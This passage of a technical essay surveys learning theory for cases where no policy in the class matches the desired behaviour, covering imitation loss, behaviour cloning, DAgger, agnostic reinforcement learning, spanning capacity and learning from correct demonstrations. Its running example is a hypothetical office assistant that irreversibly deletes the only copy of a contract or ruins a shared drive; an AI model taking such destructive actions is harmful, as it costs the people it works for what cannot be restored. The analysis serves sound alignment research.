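This is also why, in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's driving example, a car that would hit an obstacle half the time can match human drivers better than a safer one. The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the human's path. If the obstacle comes up once in a million situations and human drivers always avoid it, the 50% chance of hitting it raises the average loss by only (ln 2)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000007.

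A separate requirement for collisions solves this problem if someone has thought of the hazard, but someone must still choose how to add up failures across requirements. Counting violated requirements makes one severe violation look better than two slight ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also use the square of the amount by which a loss exceeds its threshold. Under that measure, one violation by 0.5 counts as much as 25 violations by 0.1, which may still be too little if the one violation is a fatal collision.

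### The case for the agnostic view

The agnostic view does not assume realizability. A theorem that does assume it gives no guarantee when realizability fails, and the failure may go unnoticed. The imitator that deleted the contract, for example, never asked for help because all its models were wrong in the same way. An agnostic theorem still holds for a class that bad, and its bound explicitly includes the loss of the best policy in the class.

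The guarantee also helps distinguish loss due to training from loss due to the policy class. In the example with 21,000 harmful actions, better training could prevent at most 1,000, so the developers should work on a different class or on giving the system more information. They can conclude this without knowing the best-in-class loss in advance, provided the guarantee covers their training procedure and the true loss. If the trained policy has a loss of 2.1% and the guarantee limits its excess to 0.1 percentage points, every policy in the class has a loss of at least 2%, so no amount of training within this class will meet a threshold of 1%.

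This robustness can require more data when the class does contain the target. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that choose which data to collect. In one task, the learner checks n options one at a time to find the one with the lowest loss. For some classes, a learner that assumes the class describes all the losses exactly needs only a constant number of checks, however large n is. A learner that must succeed even if one option does not fit the class needs a number of checks that grows almost in proportion to n, because that option might be the best. When the task is instead to learn a rule by choosing which cases to label, the first kind of learner can need about log n labels and the second about √n.

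If a person must review a system's behaviour for each check, the number of checks a learner needs may determine whether the review happens at all. But if one option does not fit the class, a learner that needs fewer checks may stop early and return the wrong answer with no sign of error.

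## Imitating a demonstrator the class cannot match

Current language models first learn by imitation: in pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote. Developers often then train them on demonstrations of the behavior they want. An imitator is aligned if it acts as the demonstrator does. Over a whole episode of H steps, its policy should produce each possible sequence of situations and actions about as often as the demonstrator would. A class therefore contains a perfectly aligned policy only if it contains the demonstrator's policy π_E or one that behaves identically.

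The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning. Developers collect n episodes in which the demonstrator acts, then search Π for the policy that best predicts the demonstrator's actions. They usually measure prediction error with log loss, which is ln(1/p) for each step, where p is the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. The loss is zero if p = 1 and about 2.3 if p = 0.1. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

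### How errors compound

Suppose the office assistant reorganizes a shared drive in 100 steps, and that as long as it has made no mistake, it errs with probability 1% at each step. It then finishes without an error with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If errors had no effect on later steps, it would take one wrong step on average. But the demonstrator never misfiled a folder, so the demonstrations contain no examples of how to continue after a folder has gone astray. In the worst case, every step from the first error onwards is wrong, and the expected number of wrong steps is

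Σ (1 − 0.99^t) ≈ 37,

where t runs from 1 to 100. At an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number is about 5 for 100 steps and 19 for 200 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound: a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters can make up to H²ε mistakes when it acts for itself.

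### When the demonstrator is in the class

That calculation holds the error rate per step fixed. If the class contains the demonstrator, more demonstrations reduce that rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number needed in this case does not have to grow with the horizon.

For deterministic policies, this follows from the counting argument for the realizable setting, with each whole episode counted as one example. With a million policies, 1,842 demonstrations are therefore enough for 99% confidence that the chosen policy departs from the demonstrator in at most 1% of episodes, however long the episodes are.

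This bound concerns episodes in which the demonstrator acts, but it also holds when the learner acts. Until their first disagreement, the two face the same situations with the same probabilities, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one acts. If the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected reward is therefore at most R times that chance below the demonstrator's.

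Foster and colleagues extend the result to policies that act at random. Minimizing the log loss selects the policy under which the demonstrated episodes, taken whole, are most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy π̂ satisfies

D²(π̂, π_E) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible episodes, where P and Q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an episode. It ranges from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for policies that never produce the same episode. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner loses at most 4R · D² in reward. If the demonstrator acts at random, as the people who wrote a large body of text in effect do, the bound on the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n.

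The horizon H can still matter through R, which equals H if each step can earn a reward of 1, and through the size of the class. If the class allows a separate rule for every step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction on neural networks, giving each imitator the same architecture as its demonstrator so that the class was sure to contain the demonstrator. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex demonstrator.

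Without realizability, the error rate per step has a floor that more data cannot lower. If the best policy in the class disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of steps, the loss guarantee for behaviour cloning contains a term of order RHε. Foster and colleagues note that this term is tight in general. When R = H, it becomes the H²ε term in the earlier bound.

### How much worse than the best imitator

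Training may also fail to return the best policy in the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this failure with an approximation ratio C, defined by the guarantee

D²(π̂, π_E) ≤ C · min D²(π, π_E) + s(n),

where the minimum runs over Π and s(n) tends to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. In the agnostic guarantee for single decisions, the best-in-class loss had a factor of 1. Here the factor can depend on the horizon. The distance matters because, for any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the learner's average quality is at most D below the demonstrator's, where D is the square root of D².

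A small version of a construction by Rohatgi and colleagues shows how the horizon enters. An assistant fills in forms with 100 entries each. The demonstrator writes in English, except on the 0.1% of forms that come from a French client. Another 23% of forms come from one large English client. The class contains only two policies:

- Policy A completes every English form correctly, but on a French form it writes each entry in French with a probability of only 1/10.
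- Policy B completes every French form correctly, but on the large client's forms it writes the first entry in French with probability 1/5.

Policy A spoils about 0.1% of forms and policy B spoils 4.6%. But A's log loss on a French form is 100 × ln 10, or about 230, which averages 0.23 over all forms. B's log loss on a form from the large client is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, which averages 0.05 over all forms. Given enough data, training therefore picks B, even though it spoils 46 times as many forms. If the demonstrator were in the class, it would have a log loss of zero and training would pick it over both.

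Once A has spoilt a form, every further entry on that form adds to A's log loss. With 200 entries per form, A's average log loss doubles to 0.46, although A still spoils only 0.1% of forms. Training would then select B even if B's mistakes affected twice as many forms as before.

In general, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction with log loss achieves a ratio of order

H ln(W) / δ,

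where δ is the allowed probability of failure and W limits how many times more probable any action can be under the demonstrator than under a policy in the class. In the example, W is 10. If policies in the class can give the demonstrator's actions a probability of zero or extremely close to it, there may be no finite ratio.

### What unlimited computation would achieve

The demonstrations in the example contain enough information to choose policy A. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator extracts it by comparing policies on whole episodes. For each demonstrated episode, let x be the probability of the demonstrator's actions under one policy divided by their probability under a rival. The episode then counts

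(1 − √x) / (1 + √x)

against the first policy. This score always lies between −1 and 1, so no single episode can dominate the total. The estimator adds up the scores and returns the policy that does best in its least favourable comparison.

A French form now counts at most 1 against A, instead of 230. Each of the large client's forms counts about 0.056 against B. The averages over all forms are 0.001 against A and 0.013 against B, so the estimator picks A. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the estimator's approximation ratio is constant regardless of the horizon, and that it needs nothing from the demonstrator beyond the recorded episodes. For a class of neural networks, however, the estimator is impractical because it would have to search for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time.

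### What efficient training can achieve

Two changes to ordinary training help without requiring this search. Developers can train several policies on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them, which removes the factor 1/δ. If the demonstrator is a model whose probabilities developers can read, they can mix a little of its probability into each candidate's during training. This replaces W with a quantity that depends only on H and n. Neither change removes the factor H.

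Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that builds a policy from separate losses for each step, there is a problem on which the ratio is at least proportional to H. In their construction, however, the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2^(−H). At H = 100, multiplying that by 100 still gives less than 10⁻²⁸. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee but does not show a failure large enough to notice. The example with the forms is more worrying in practice, because the difference between 0.1% and 4.6% is easy to see, but it applies only to log loss.

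Rohatgi and colleagues study whether any other efficient method can do better, using a simplified language model that computes the probability of the next token from a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Such models are easy to train when the class contains the demonstrator. For the case where it does not, the researchers prove that no polynomial-time algorithm, even one that may return a policy outside the class, can achieve a ratio that grows much more slowly than every power of H. The proof assumes that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. It does not rule out a ratio such as √H.

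The paper also gives an algorithm that trades computation for accuracy when the vocabulary has two tokens. It divides each episode into chunks of K steps and applies a relaxed form of the ρ-estimator to each chunk, which gives a ratio of about H/K. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K, but the exponent grows with K. With K = H^(1/3), the ratio falls to about H^(2/3) and the running time rises to roughly e^(H^(2/3)). For H = 1,000, reducing the ratio from about 1,000 to 100 would take around e^100, or 10⁴³, operations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

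### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Another way to deal with compounding errors is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the learner's mistakes create. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger):

1. Train a policy on episodes in which the demonstrator acts.
2. Let the policy act, and have the demonstrator state the right action in every situation it encounters.
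3. Add these answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take over some of the steps, so that a poor policy does not spend its episodes in irrelevant situations. For suitable losses and enough data, Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uH rounds, one of the policies has a total cost of at most

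J(π_E) + uHε_N + O(1),

where J(π_E) is the demonstrator's cost and O(1) is a constant that does not grow with H. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. The number ε_N is the lowest average loss that any one policy in the class achieves over all the situations encountered in N rounds of training. With 100 steps, u = 1 and ε_N = 1%, the middle term is a single wrong step, compared with 37 in the worst case without queries.

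The guarantee therefore still requires a policy in the class that does well in the situations encountered during training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, lists this among the conditions behind DAgger's improved bounds. The guarantee also requires mistakes to be recoverable. Both conditions can fail for an assistant whose policies ignore reversibility. The demonstrator can answer "decline" to every request for an irreversible deletion, but the policies cannot tell these requests from harmless ones. If the assistant deletes the only copy of a contract, even the demonstrator cannot restore it, so u is large.

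Foster and colleagues prove that if the class does contain the demonstrator, then without further assumptions about the class, no learner that queries can improve on the horizon dependence of behaviour cloning with log loss. Queries do help with some classes, such as those with a separate rule for every step. They also help when the demonstrator's first action is very hard to imitate but a simple second action corrects any mistake, because a learner that queries can learn the correction in a few episodes and ignore the first action.

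Outside the realizable setting, the learner has another reason to interact with the environment. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* points out that a learner that cannot match the expert everywhere will make some mistakes, and that it must try its actions to find out which mistakes are serious. The 2025 paper also recommends practising in situations that good policies within the learner's ability would reach. For example, if the demonstrator reorganizes the drive by a fast route that leaves no room for error, a limited assistant may do better to learn a slower route that the demonstrator never takes.

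### Recent versions of DAgger

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied DAgger to language models that repair software over many turns. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. At each turn, either the student or the teacher was picked at random to act, with the teacher picked less often as training went on. The teacher supplied the right action at every turn, whichever model acted. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the smaller student resolved 27.3% and the larger 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method.

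That alternative also trains on situations the student reaches by itself, so those situations alone cannot explain the gain over it. Li and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the teacher's turns, which keep a weak student's early attempts from failing before they contain anything useful. The student is so much smaller than its teacher that it probably cannot match it everywhere, but the experiment does not measure how closely the best possible student could match it.

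A human expert usually cannot answer at every turn, although a model can. *When and What to Teach* (2026) notes that DAgger assumes unrestricted access to the expert, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that people find it difficult to give good corrections when control keeps switching between them and a robot. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the number of queries needed can also become enormous if the expert is outside the class.

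Several variants therefore limit how often they query the expert. HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over. ThriftyDAgger asks for help when several trained policies disagree, which suggests the situation is unfamiliar, or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low, which suggests it is risky. According to *Physical AI*, ThriftyDAgger's success depends on the accuracy of both estimates. When the class is inadequate, all the policies may agree on a wrong action, as could the models in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's querying imitator.

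### Long agent runs

None of these theorems shows that an agent trained by imitation must fail on long tasks. The upper bounds limit how badly training can go. The lower bounds show that some problems are hard, but they don't establish that software repair or office work is among them. The theorems also don't cover the reinforcement learning that many agents undergo after imitation.

The guarantee does weaken as the number of steps grows. For an example that ignores constants and δ, suppose W = 10 and the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator. Its average quality is then at most 0.03 below the demonstrator's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the policy that log loss selects over 100 steps, the bound on the squared distance is 230 × 0.001 = 0.23, which allows a shortfall of 0.48. Over 10,000 steps, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 2, the largest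 possible squared distance.

Longer episodes also make it less likely that the class contains a close match. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures a policy's mismatch as the probability that it departs from the expert at least once in an episode, using the higher of its values in training and deployment. A policy with an independent 1% chance of departing at each step has a mismatch of 63% over 100 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether closeness over whole sequences is a meaningful standard in language model pretraining. Two good writers would almost never produce the same long text, so a large distance does not necessarily mean poor writing.

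Developers who want an agent to follow a demonstrator closely should measure the share of episodes in which the agent departs from the demonstrator at least once. A per-step error rate of 1% over 100-step episodes can mean that the agent is wrong at every step in 1% of episodes or at one step in every episode. If the demonstrator is deterministic, developers can use demonstrations held back from training to estimate this share without letting the agent act, because the share is the same whether the agent or the demonstrator is in control.

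## Reinforcement learning without a good policy in the class

A learner can also work without a demonstrator, by trying actions and observing the results. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many current agents, a policy acts for H steps per episode and earns rewards along the way. Its value V^π is the expected total reward of an episode, which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. If the reward reflects what the company wants, the company can count a policy as aligned when its value reaches a threshold, such as 0.98.

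In agnostic reinforcement learning, the learner receives a class Π and must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy π̂ with

V^π̂ ≥ max V^π − ε,

where the maximum runs over Π. Nobody assumes that Π contains an optimal policy for the environment. As with single decisions, a learner can therefore meet this standard with a policy that the company would reject.

### What other methods assume

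Most theory about large environments assumes the learner has more than a list of policies. Model-based methods assume that a given class of models contains the true rules for how the environment responds to actions. Value-based methods assume that a class of functions contains Q*(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards.

Both assumptions imply that some policy class of the same size contains an optimal policy, because each model or value function can be replaced by the policy that always takes the action it rates highest. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Gene Li's thesis, points out that the reverse is not true. For example, "decline every irreversible change" may be the optimal policy in some offices, but predicting the harm from each deletion would require knowing about every project there.

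Value-based guarantees are also fragile, because many of them require Bellman completeness. A Bellman update computes new value estimates from the immediate reward and the old estimates for the next situation. A class is Bellman complete if updating any function in it gives another function in the class. Adding a single function can violate this condition, so developers who enlarge the class to make it more realistic may lose the guarantee.

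### A lock with a million combinations

A learner that assumes less can need many more episodes. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions each. One of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing. The class Π contains every fixed sequence. A failed episode rules out only the sequence the learner tried, so the learner needs about 524,000 episodes on average to identify the rewarded sequence, and up to 1,048,575 in the worst case.

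The lock is hard to learn because each episode tests only one policy, whereas each past request in the office assistant's sample could be used to evaluate all million policies. The best-in-class loss doesn't contribute to the difficulty, since this class contains a perfect policy.

If a light went out after the first wrong action, every failure would reveal one correct step, and 21 episodes would be enough. But a learner guaranteed to compete with the best sequence in every environment must also do so on the lock without the light.

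For A actions and S situations, a known result says that some policy classes require a number of episodes of order

min{A^H, |Π|, SA} / ε².

Three simple methods nearly match the three terms. The learner can try every policy in turn, study every situation separately, or act at random and use the same episodes to evaluate all the policies. The third method is called importance sampling. For each policy, the learner keeps the episodes in which every action agrees with that policy and multiplies their rewards by A^H to make up for the discarded ones. In the lock, only about one random episode in a million agrees with any given sequence.

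### Spanning capacity

The formula describes the worst class, and many classes are easier. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how hard a particular class Π is by its spanning capacity, C(Π). This is the largest number of different situation-action pairs that the policies in Π together reach at a single step, over all steps and all deterministic environments. An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

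For the fixed sequences, C(Π) is 1,048,576. In a much easier class, each policy carries out every step except in one particular situation, where it declines. With a million possible situations at each of 20 steps, this class contains 20 million policies, but its spanning capacity is only 21. In a deterministic environment, a policy that never declines follows a single path. Each policy in Π either stays on that path or leaves it at one of at most 20 points, after which it never declines again. If policies may have up to three exceptions, the capacity rises to 1,351.

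A class that looks simple can have a large capacity. Suppose a policy carries out requests that cost less than some limit, and the limit can take 1,024 values. An environment can run a binary search for the limit, starting with a request of middling cost and using the policy's decision to choose whether the next one is cheaper or more expensive. Each decision halves the number of possible limits, so after 10 requests all 1,024 policies have reached different states. If the limit can be any real number, the capacity is 2^H.

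In the worst case, any learner needs on the order of C(Π) episodes to find a reward. The reward can be at any one of the C(Π) pairs, without the learner knowing which, and an episode visits only one pair at each step.

With a simulator that the learner can set to any situation, a small capacity is also sufficient. The learner starts at the first situation and asks the simulator for one outcome of each action that some policy in Π would take there. It does the same for the situations that result, and continues to the last step. The outcomes form a tree, which is itself a small deterministic environment, so it contains at most H · C(Π) pairs. On this tree the learner can calculate what every policy in Π would have earned. It then builds more trees and averages the results. Jia and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most of order

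H · C(Π) · ln(|Π|/δ) / ε²,

and that no method can improve on this by more than a factor of about H · ln|Π|.

For the 20 million policies with one exception each, a tree has at most 230 pairs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 4,400 trees, or roughly a million queries. Trying each policy once would take 20 million episodes.

### Why ordinary episodes are harder

Outside a simulator, a learner usually cannot return to a situation at will and has to start each episode from the beginning. Jia and colleagues prove that a small spanning capacity is no longer enough in this setting. For some classes, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H, and faster than any fixed power of C(Π) and 1/ε.

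Their hard case consists of 2^(2H) locks, and each episode presents one at random. On a small share of the locks, the best policy earns a reward with probability 3/4, and any departure from it lowers that probability to 1/2. On the others, the learner's actions don't affect the reward. The situations look the same whether or not the learner has made a mistake. With a simulator, the learner could return to one lock until it had worked out the combination. But with H = 20 there are about 1.1 trillion locks, so in a million ordinary episodes the learner would encounter fewer than one repeated lock on average.

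The learner cannot get around this by using episodes on one lock to learn about policies on other locks, because any two policies in the class differ on a large share of situations. The policies with one exception each are easier because they agree on nearly every situation. The learner can use 21 test policies. One never declines, and each of the other 20 always declines at one particular step. An episode without refusals is evidence about every policy whose exception did not come up. An episode with a refusal at step 7 is evidence about the policy whose exception is the situation at that step.

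Jia and colleagues generalize this overlap to the sunflower property, which requires every policy in Π to behave like one of a few core policies unless it passes through one of a few situations specific to that policy. Their algorithm POPLER learns efficiently from ordinary episodes if the class has this property and a small spanning capacity, although they do not know whether the property is necessary. POPLER evaluates every policy in Π individually, so its running time grows with the size of the class, which makes it too slow for neural networks.

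### Ratings from an expert outside the class

People often help a learner by rating its actions. In the version Jia and colleagues study, the learner can name any situation and action, and an expert states the exact total reward they would expect if they took over after that action.

If the expert's own policy is in Π, such ratings remove the dependence on spanning capacity. An algorithm called AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that asks for ratings instead of correct actions, then needs a number of episodes and ratings of order

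A²H² ln(|Π|/δ) / ε².

For all fixed sequences of 40 binary actions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 21 million, ignoring a constant factor. A lock of that length has 1.1 trillion combinations.

If the expert's policy is outside Π, this advantage can disappear. Jia and colleagues state this result informally as their Theorem 9 and sketch the proof. The office assistant can illustrate their construction. It makes 20 binary choices while reorganizing a shared drive. One sequence of choices finishes the job and earns a reward of 1, and the sequence that differs from it only in the last choice ruins the drive. Every other sequence leaves the drive with one of 2,097,152 faults, chosen at random. For each fault, one of two repairs works and earns a reward of 1, but no pattern connects the faults to their repairs. The expert knows the correct repair for every fault, while each policy in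 Π follows a fixed sequence of choices and then attempts the same repair whatever the fault.

The best policy in Π earns 1, the same as the expert. But when the learner asks about any of the first 19 choices, the expert rates both options at 1, because the expert could later repair any mistake. The ratings differ in only one of the 524,288 possible situations before the last choice. The learner must find that situation or learn roughly half of the repairs, and either way it needs hundreds of thousands of queries, even if it also has a simulator.

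The ratings accurately measure how well the expert could continue, but that is the wrong measure for the assistant, which cannot continue in that way. The same problem can arise when human reviewers approve an agent's intermediate steps because they themselves could still finish the work well. Jia and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a class of neural networks contains the policy of the people who give feedback.

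Rating each step by what the assistant would go on to achieve removes this mismatch, but it would not solve the learner's problem here. If each repair works for half of the faults, nearly every choice would get a rating of about one half. A reviewer who demonstrated the one sequence that needs no repair would solve the problem at once, but the expert's ratings give the reviewer no reason to prefer that sequence. The theorem therefore limits what ratings of actions can achieve in the worst case and leaves open how much people can convey through explanations.

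### Access to the environment

Spanning capacity assumes the most difficult environment for a class, and real environments may be less difficult. The coverability coefficient is one way to measure the difficulty of a particular environment. At each step, every pair of situation and action has a highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches it. The coefficient is the sum of these probabilities at the step where the sum is largest. If all the policies lead to the same 40 pairs, the coefficient is at most 40. The spanning capacity equals the highest coefficient that any environment can produce.

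*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* proves that no learner can succeed with few episodes in every environment where this coefficient is small, even with a simulator. In one family of environments the coefficient stays constant, yet every learner needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. Value-based methods can benefit from a small coefficient, so a learner that doesn't assume a realizable value function gives up, among other things, the ability to exploit an easy environment.

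The thesis also compares several ways in which a learner can reach situations:

| Access | Result without assuming an optimal policy in Π |
|---|---|
| Episodes from the usual start | Small spanning capacity is not enough, but it is together with the sunflower property |
| Simulator that can be set to any situation | The number of queries grows with the spanning capacity |
| Episodes that can also start from a broad sample of situations | No algorithm is efficient in general |
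| Broad starts, plus returns to situations already seen | An efficient algorithm exists if a small number of hidden states generates all observations |

The last case could describe an agent that sees millions of different screens, each of which shows one of a few dozen underlying states of a program. Developers who train software agents can often provide this kind of access, because they can save a snapshot of a virtual computer and restore it. They cannot return a customer or a power grid to an earlier state. All these results also assume that the learner can start again after a disastrous episode, an assumption that fails in environments with traps.

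### When small improvements lead to the best policy

In practice, developers improve a neural policy step by step, and this search can get stuck. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) gives a condition under which one common step-by-step method approaches the best policy in the class. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by the same authors, extends the analysis to other methods and to the amount of data needed.

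They work with an expected cost J(π) instead of a reward. Let G(π) be the fastest rate at which the cost falls when one begins to mix π with some other policy in Π, using the same proportions in every situation. The condition, called variational gradient dominance, is that

J(π) − min J(π′) ≤ ν · G(π) + ε₀

for every π in Π, where the minimum runs over Π and ν and ε₀ are constants. So if a policy is much worse than the best in the class, some small change must improve it noticeably. The constant ε₀ is the part of the gap that the method may never close.

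The condition can hold even when Π contains no good policy. In a one-step episode, the cost is a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities, and the condition holds with ν = 1 and ε₀ = 0 for any class. Older guarantees required completeness, which means that for every policy in Π, the class also contains one that takes the best action in every situation, assuming the first policy chooses all later actions. Completeness implies that Π contains an optimal policy.

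The lock shows how the condition can fail. Let a policy choose the correct action with some probability at each step, and let the cost be 1 minus the reward. If all 20 probabilities are 1/2, the gap to the best policy is almost 1, but G is only 20/1,048,576, so ν would have to be at least about 52,000 unless ε₀ makes up the difference. If the policy is certain to get two or more steps wrong, no small change helps, so G is zero and ε₀ must be 1, which makes the guarantee empty.

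Under the condition, Sherman and colleagues prove a bound for Conservative Policy Iteration, a classic method that in each round finds the most promising policy in Π and mixes a small share of it into the current one. After K rounds, the gap to the best policy in the class is at most

8(2ν² + 1)H³/K + 2νε + ε₀,

where ε is the error in each round's search and H is now 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. If γ = 0.9, ν = 1 and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, total cost ranges from 0 to 10. Reducing the first term to 5% of that range takes 48,000 rounds. The method must also store the policy from every round, which is impractical with 48,000 large networks. Sherman and colleagues analyse three alternatives that keep at most two networks in memory, but their proofs require Π to be convex, so that mixing any two policies in Π always gives another policy in Π.

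### Which conditions neural policies could meet

Neural networks almost certainly have a large spanning capacity, since a single artificial neuron can compare a cost with an arbitrary limit, which is enough for a capacity of 2^H. They are also unlikely to have the sunflower property, because two networks can behave differently in almost every situation. Networks with a fixed architecture don't generally form a convex class, because reproducing the average of two networks' outputs may take a larger network.

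Variational gradient dominance is more promising, partly because developers can estimate ν during training. Sherman and colleagues did so with neural policies in four small environments, including simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. But they measured each gap from the lowest cost reached in that run, so the estimates do not measure how far each run ended from the best policy in the class. In the two Atari games, some runs may have ended in a local optimum.

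The estimates also cover only the policies that training passed through, while the condition applies to every policy in Π. This difference may explain much of the practical success of reinforcement learning. If imitation has already produced a policy that takes each correct step of the lock with probability 0.9, about 12% of its episodes earn the reward. The gap to the best policy is then 0.88 and G is 0.27, a ratio of about 3.3 instead of 52,000. The class and the lock have not changed, so the condition still fails for Π as a whole. Developers who start from a good pretrained model may therefore never encounter the policies for which it fails, but no theorem about the class can guarantee this in advance.

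## Assuming that the goal, rather than the policy, is in the class

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that can be measured. When nobody can write that reward down, developers can try to infer it from what people do, such as the answers they write, the orders they give or the responses they prefer. Instead of assuming that Π contains an aligned policy, theorems about such methods usually assume that the true reward, which scores actions as the company would, belongs to a class R of candidate rewards, and that people choose their actions according to a stated model.

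### Many correct answers, one simple rule

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a system that learns to answer questions from examples of correct answers, as language models do when developers fine-tune them on demonstrations. A reward r*(x, y) is 1 if answer y to question x is correct and 0 otherwise. The value V(π) of a policy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and the learner must return a policy π̂ with

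V(π̂) ≥ V(π_E) − ε,

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy.

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in approach or wording. The guarantees for behaviour cloning require a class that describes which of these solutions a particular demonstrator would write, and how often. Joshi and colleagues assume only that r* belongs to a known finite class R, so the class only has to describe what makes a solution correct, and the demonstrator's habits can be arbitrarily complex.

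If the demonstrator is always right, this assumption is strictly weaker than assuming that Π contains the demonstrator. Any finite Π can be turned into a reward class no larger than Π by defining, for each policy, a reward that accepts exactly the answers that policy might give. The reverse does not hold. Suppose R contains only a reward that accepts every answer to every question. A learner then needs no data to be right, but with infinitely many questions, no amount of data lets it match how often the demonstrator gives each answer.

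### Why maximum likelihood fails

Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. To do this with a reward class, developers must first derive a policy class from it. Joshi and colleagues show that two natural choices of policy class fail.

One choice is to allow every policy whose answers some reward in R accepts. Suppose the office assistant can archive or delete old files. One reward accepts only archiving, another accepts both, and the first is the true reward. The demonstrator always archives. The policy that always archives gives the demonstrations a probability of 1, but so does a policy that archives the files in the training data and deletes all others, so maximum likelihood can select either.

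The other choice is to allow only one policy per reward, which picks uniformly among the answers the reward accepts. Suppose the true reward accepts 101 answers to a question, a false one accepts 100, and they have one answer in common, which the demonstrator always gives. The policy for the false reward gives this answer with probability 1/100, and the policy for the true reward gives it with probability 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward's policy, which is wrong 99% of the time, and more data only increases that policy's likelihood advantage.

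### Learning without finding the true reward

The method that Joshi and colleagues propose instead goes through the demonstrations one at a time:

1. Give every reward in R a weight of 1.
2. For the next question, choose the answer with the most support, meaning the largest total weight of rewards that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer and remove every reward that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer, then return to step 2.

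In both examples above, this learner is right from the start, because only the demonstrated answer has the support of both rewards.

The total weight never rises. Step 4 adds the weight of the rewards that accept the demonstrated answer but not the learner's. Step 3 has already removed the rewards that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrated one, and these weighed at least as much, because the learner chose the answer with the most support. The true reward is never removed, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so

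M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, although nobody tells it which answers were mistakes. Without the doubling in step 4, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |R|.

To answer new questions, the learner saves its rule at every step and picks one of the saved rules at random each time. Each rule was tested on a fresh question, so after m demonstrations the expected error rate is at most 19/m, or 1% for 1,900 demonstrations. For a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, Joshi and colleagues prove a bound of

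(16 log₂|R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / m,

which requires about 41,000 demonstrations for 99% confidence in the same error rate. Neither figure depends on how many correct answers a question has. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner can still compete with the demonstrator's accuracy, but in the worst case the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The method is not yet practical for neural networks, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every reward in R. It also depends on r* being in R, since otherwise no weight is guaranteed to survive and double. If the demonstrations contradict every reward in R, the learner ends up with an empty list, which reveals the problem. But demonstrations never mark an answer as wrong, so they cannot reveal that every reward in R is too permissive. Suppose every reward in R accepts both archiving and deleting, since both free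 up space, while the company wants contracts archived. The demonstrator archives each contract, which contradicts no reward in R and supports deleting as much as archiving. The learner may therefore keep deleting contracts however many demonstrations it sees.

### What a Bayesian learner settles on

A learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule may never run out of hypotheses, even if all of them are false. With independent observations, it becomes certain of the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. Suppose 50% of the assistant's clean-ups harm the company, but the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that 20% do or that 90% do. The divergence of the truth from the first is

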